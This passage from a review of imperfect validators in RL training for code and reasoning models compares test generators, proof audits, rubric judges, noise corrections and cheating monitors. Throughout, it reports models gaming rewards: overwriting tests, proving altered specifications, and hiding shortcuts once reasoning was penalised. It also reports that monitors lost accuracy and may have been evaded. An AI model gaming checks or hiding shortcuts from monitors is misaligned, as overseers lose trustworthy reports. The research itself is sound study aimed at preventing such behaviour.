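| Learned reward | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| Static analyser and learned reward | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and learned reward | 51.95 | 77.26 |

Averaging the analyser's score with the learned reward worked no better than using the analyser alone, at either model size. Both inspect source code, so a program might mislead both in the same way. Adding FALCON to either one raised the held-out score by 13.7 to 22.8 points. The training reward rose in all six settings. In the 3B model, the analyser's reward and the learned reward each kept rising while the held-out score fell.

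How the reward is calculated helps explain why FALCON made a difference. In the analyser setting, a program that passes every unit test and triggers no alert receives the full reward of 1, even if an attack would succeed. When FALCON supplies half of the security score and one of its probes succeeds, the same program receives 0.75. A secure program still receives 1, so the reward again favours fixing the weakness.

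The combinations also did better than FALCON alone, perhaps because the analyser and the learned reward can detect weaknesses that FALCON's probes miss. During training, FALCON counted a program as secure whenever it found no clear violation. It also reused a fixed set of probes for each task, so the generator could have learned to withstand only those attacks. It is unclear whether the analyser or the learned reward is the better addition, since the learned reward helped more at 7B and the analyser at 3B.

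Le and colleagues were testing their own method, and they ran each setting three times. The hidden security tests also run the program, which may favour a reward based on execution over one based on reading code. A program with a weakness that neither the probes nor the hidden tests trigger would count as a success. Le and colleagues combined scores only by averaging, so the experiment does not show whether requiring every validator to accept would work better.

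### Varying the simulator

Randomising a simulator's settings also combines validators, because the generator's expected reward becomes an average over many slightly different simulators. However, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolySim* that randomising the settings doesn't change how a simulator models contact or calculates motion. They therefore trained controllers for a humanoid robot in three different simulators at once, then tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo, without further training.

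Across 14 movements, controllers trained in all three simulators succeeded in 56.4% of MuJoCo trials. Those trained in only one succeeded in 3.6%, 12.1% or 50.0%, depending on the simulator. The paper's headline gain of 52.8 points is over the worst of the three, and the gain over the best was 6.4 points. Adding a simulator did not always help, since combining the two weaker ones gave 10.0%, below the 12.1% that one of them achieved alone.

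Controllers trained in one simulator with random settings succeeded in 10% of trials, against 100% for those trained in three simulators. This large difference may not be typical, because the comparison covers only one movement. Lei and colleagues also ran controllers successfully on a real robot, but they report no comparison there with training in one simulator. Using more simulators will not reveal an effect that all of them omit, such as the joints coming apart in the RoboBuilder experiments.

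### Choosing a second validator

The kind of evidence that validators examine seems to matter more than the number of validators. In FALCON's tests, GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 61.2% of the time from source code and 88.0% of the time from traces, and two other models improved by 16 and 18 points with traces. The comparison somewhat favours traces, because they came from the benchmark's own attacks, so the models did not have to devise any themselves. EmbodiedStudio offers weaker support from another field, since its scenes were more stable when both an independent reviewer and the agent that built them examined them.

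Developers can test a possible second validator by running it on bad outputs that their current validator accepts. Suppose the current validator accepts 5% of bad outputs. If the second validator also accepts 5% but shares half of the first one's mistakes, 2.5% of bad outputs pass both. If it accepts 20% but errs independently, 1% pass both. The less accurate validator is therefore the better addition, provided that it does not reject too many good outputs. In the 7B experiment, the learned reward was likewise the weakest security score on its own but the best addition to FALCON.

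Like the error rates themselves, the overlap may change during training, so developers would need to repeat the check on new outputs.

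## Trials of stronger validators and corrected rewards

Developers can repair or replace a faulty validator, or keep it and adjust its rewards. Researchers have tried both approaches in training. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every remedy in their survey had been tested against only one kind of error. A method that works against random errors may therefore do nothing about a trick the generator has learned.

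### Tests aimed at likely mistakes

Random inputs can miss a whole class of bad programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree (a branching structure of linked points) to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. It would pass a suite of random trees, because their paths are short and it finishes in time, but it is far too slow on a tree that forms one long chain.

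HardTestGen, a system for generating tests, has a language model write some small inputs directly and write programs that generate larger ones. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, the model writes a separate generator for each answer. The model also describes flawed solutions, works out where they would fail, and writes generators for those cases. For the expected outputs, the system runs up to eight human solutions and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The tests cover 26,600 competition problems, and the language model cost an average of $0.23 per problem, or about $6,100 in total. The method depends on human solutions, which most software tasks lack.

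He and colleagues compared the new tests' verdicts with official verdicts from competition websites. Among programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 79% of those that the new tests accepted were correct, compared with 61% for TACO, an existing collection. The new tests also accepted 92% of the correct programs, while TACO accepted 79%. On the hardest problems, 56% of the programs that the new tests accepted were correct, compared with 18% for TACO, so 44% were still wrong.

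They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated it on 105 other problems.

| Model | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The difference in the last column is eight problems, and the difference on single attempts is fewer than three. With so few problems, the evidence is encouraging but weak. It suggests that Zhang's finding that MBPP's thin tests do almost no harm may not extend to harder problems, where more of the accepted programs are wrong. The new tests reduced both kinds of error, so we cannot tell which reduction helped.

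### Programs and tests from the same model

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that removes the need for reference solutions by training one model to write both programs and tests. CURE still needs some trusted tests for each task.

For each task, the model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests. The harness runs every program on both the generated tests and the trusted tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes all of them. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each incorrect program it rejects. A generated test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each incorrect program it accepts. The model then trains on both sets of rewards.

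The table uses the same eight programs for the shared-elements task, of which two are correct, one has the set bug and five have other faults. It shows what three generated tests would earn, assuming that three of the last five programs handle an empty list and all five fail on [6,8,1].

| Generated test | Programs it accepts | Reward if the trusted tests catch the set bug | Reward if they miss it |
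|---|---|---|---|
| [6,8,1] with itself, expecting 1, 6, 8 | The two correct ones | +6 | 0 |
| Empty second list, expecting an empty list | The two correct ones, the buggy one and three others | +2 | +2 |
| [6,8,1] with itself, expecting 8, 1, 6 | Only the buggy one | −1 | 0 |

A generated test that exposes a bug earns the highest reward when the trusted tests also catch that bug. If they miss it, the harness counts the buggy program as correct. The test that exposes the bug then appears to reject a correct program and earns nothing, while a lenient test that passes the program earns the highest reward. A gap in the trusted tests can therefore spread to the generated ones.

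The trusted tests also prevent the model from earning rewards when its programs and tests share an error. If generated tests decided a program's reward, the model could write programs that always return an empty list and tests that always expect one, and both would score perfectly. Under CURE, such programs fail the trusted tests. Wang and colleagues also point out that rewarding a test only for accepting every correct program would encourage trivial tests that accept any program.

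After training, the generated tests can help choose among programs. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are correct. Let $p_{01}$ be the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that it passes an incorrect one. With enough independent tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong program if

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00} > 0.$$

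Suppose 60% of the tests are correct and a wrong program passes half of the correct ones. If it also passes 10% of the incorrect tests, $\mu$ is 0.26 and adding tests helps. If it passes 80% of them, because they contain the same misunderstanding as the program, $\mu$ is −0.02 and adding tests makes the choice worse. The second case is a real risk when the same model writes the program and the tests.

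CURE used 4,500 training problems to improve the coding accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.3%, and by 9.0% when generated tests were used to choose the best of several programs. Wang and colleagues also used the trained model's tests as the reward for training another model, and report gains competitive with those from labelled tests. The generated tests then determine a program's reward, so CURE's safeguard against shared errors no longer applies.

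### Rewards based on proofs

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every possible input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. A program verifier breaks the proof into smaller claims, called obligations, and checks each one.

In one example, the model must write a program that finds the position of a number in a list. The specification has three parts. The result must lie between 0 and the list's length, the list must contain the number at that position unless the result equals the length, and no earlier position may contain it. If the model deleted the second part, the verifier would accept a program that always returns 0, because that program satisfies the other two. The model could also get a submission accepted by inserting a statement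 that makes the verifier assume a claim instead of proving it.

Ma and colleagues therefore added an integrity audit that overrides the verifier. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. An honest attempt that proves only some of the obligations gets partial credit. The harness fixes the list of obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

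| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs, training with a reward that gave partial credit raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that gave credit only for complete proofs, the rate reached 71.0%. Both rewards refused credit for unsound proofs, so the difference comes from partial credit. When the program was already written and the model only had to supply the proof, partial credit made little difference (76.7% against 75.2%).

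These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ma and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint on the held-out tasks. In a further experiment, the model also had to fix the software project itself, and they checked its fixes with the project's own tests. The share of held-out issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But training rewarded both the fixes and the proofs, so the rise does not show that learning to prove things makes a model better at repairing software.

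The audit guards against changes to the specification but does not detect requirements that were missing from the start, as in some of the Lean statements discussed earlier.

### A better judge with the same rubric

Open-ended answers rarely have a formal specification, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions.

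Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models formed a reference panel that did not influence training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on scientific ones. Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted only 10.3% of the medical criteria, so an audit at that point would have badly underestimated the problem.

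The rise could have happened even if the generator had not learned to fool the weak judge, because once real progress slows, a larger share of new credits will be mistakes even if the judge errs as often as before. But later in training, the generator trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

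The strong judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Without the rubric, it found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore raise its score more by adding material than by checking it.

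The panel's overall preferences are not ground truth either, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, the strong judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality in both fields. Preventing the remaining decline would require changing the rubric, for example by adding penalties for false claims, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not test.

### Correcting for known error rates

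If a validator's errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards without changing the validator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two such corrections.

Their backward correction reverses the formula for the expected reward. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward and divides by Youden's index:

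$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, $J$ is 0.7. A pass then earns 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a failure earns about −0.29. Correct programs pass 90% of the time, so their average reward is 1, and that of wrong programs is 0. If $J$ is close to zero, dividing by it produces very large rewards and penalties, which makes training erratic. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

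The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$, which is 0.1 here. It works because training responds to differences between rewards, not their overall level. It gives a pass a weight of $\rho^-$, or 0.1, and a failure a weight of $-(1-\rho^-)$, or −0.9. Correct programs then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, whatever the false-positive rate. Wrong programs average 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, so training still moves the model away from them.

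Developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. When Cai and colleagues added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real validators, Gupta and Joshi report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also treats errors as random flips and estimates their rates before correcting for them. It reports gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics with learned reward models.

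### Errors that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on errors that were not random. They replaced the answer keys of mathematics problems with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the same model on those problems. With half the keys wrong, they tried five modified versions of GRPO, including the forward correction with the true error rates. None did consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

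A correction based only on the pass-or-fail verdict gives every passing answer the same reward, so it can't reverse the ranking of two answers to the same question. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the model often answers 10 and the answer key also lists 10. Every answer of 10 then passes and every answer of 12 fails. The backward correction changes their rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.14 and −0.29, and the forward correction changes them to 0.1 and −0.9. The wrong answer still gets the higher reward in both cases.

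The faulty keys also reward answers that the model already tends to give. When all the keys were wrong, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The resulting model scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys.

Zhu and Kang found the same problem with naturally occurring errors in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372. Repairing the answer keys was the only remedy that worked. Models trained on the corrected version scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original, and the forward correction did not reliably reduce the gap.

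Nobody in Gupta and Joshi's survey had tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. There is little reason to expect either to work, because a program with the set bug gets the same verdict as a correct program, and therefore the same corrected reward.

### Penalties for detected shortcuts

A monitor can provide information that the verdict lacks. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems where it could overwrite the tests, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. Without countermeasures, the trained model cheated on about 79% of new problems. They compared deducting reward from attempts that a monitor flagged with screening, which leaves those attempts out of the update.

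With a perfect monitor, penalties and screening both kept cheating below 1% without reducing the number of problems the model solved honestly. With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening but did more damage to coding ability. The penalty applies to the whole program, so a false alarm discourages good code.

A small calculation shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose a pass earns 1, the monitor flags a share $q$ of cheats and a share $f$ of honest attempts, and each flag costs $c$. A cheat then earns $1-qc$ on average and an honest failure earns $-fc$. Cheating is worse than failing honestly only if

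$$c > \frac{1}{q-f}.$$

If a correct solution earns a reward of 1, the penalty for cheating must exceed 1 divided by the monitor's Youden index, which is the share of cheats it flags minus the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both cheats and honest attempts requires a penalty above 1.25, and one that is right 70% of the time requires a penalty above 2.5. Wong and colleagues set the penalty at 1, equal to the reward for a correct solution. With the 90% monitor, one of three runs learned to cheat. Correct solutions still earned far more than cheating, which may explain why the other two runs did not learn to cheat.

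A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, but using it as a penalty almost eliminated cheating. A language model used as a monitor caught most cheating, but only about half its verdicts were right, and the generator became worse at coding. Wong and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which gave modest and unreliable protection.

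*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases penalties on internal activations, as Wu and Tang did. It trains its monitor to recognise attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, while the model kept producing honest, correct solutions. The prompts explicitly encouraged shortcuts, which were rare without that encouragement, so the experiment shows that a penalty can suppress cheating that a prompt elicits, but it is weaker evidence about cheating that a model discovers by itself.

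The effect of a penalty also depends on what it applies to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reports on a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Whether validators need constant rebuilding

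The Qwen team adds newly discovered shortcuts to its monitor throughout training, which makes sense if a better generator will eventually defeat any fixed validator. Some evidence supports this view. In the runs by Wong and colleagues where the model learned to cheat despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points. In one of those runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the language model monitor was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to establish that the model had learned to evade detection.

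Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained a judge on strings of text known to fool it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A fresh search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Other fixed validators remained reliable during training. The strong judge in the rubric study showed no upward trend in errors, the monitor in *HACKTRACE* stayed accurate as the generator changed, and Zhang saw no growth in false positives over 800 steps with MBPP's original tests. But these experiments used small generators and followed each through a single training run, so they don't establish whether a validator that lasts for one run will still work for the next, more capable model.

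Rebuilding also makes scores from before and after the change incomparable, and new tests may reject correct programs, as most of Rajan's first repairs did. More accurate validators sometimes bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. An approach that needed less computation, because it ran a small language model only when the rules rejected an answer, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

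More computation does not seem to be a good substitute for a better validator. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments with two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The researchers added errors to the verdicts and increased the number of rollouts per problem, but the models trained on noisy verdicts remained less accurate even with much more computation.

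The case is therefore weak both for rebuilding a validator on a fixed schedule and for auditing it once and trusting it from then on. A developer could instead use a stronger reference to check a sample of newly rewarded outputs at regular intervals, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. If the share of mistakes rose, the developer would have reason to intervene and could use the sample to decide whether to change the judge or the rubric. Repairs can also be selective. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst MBPP test suites removed about half of the false positives that Zhang had found.
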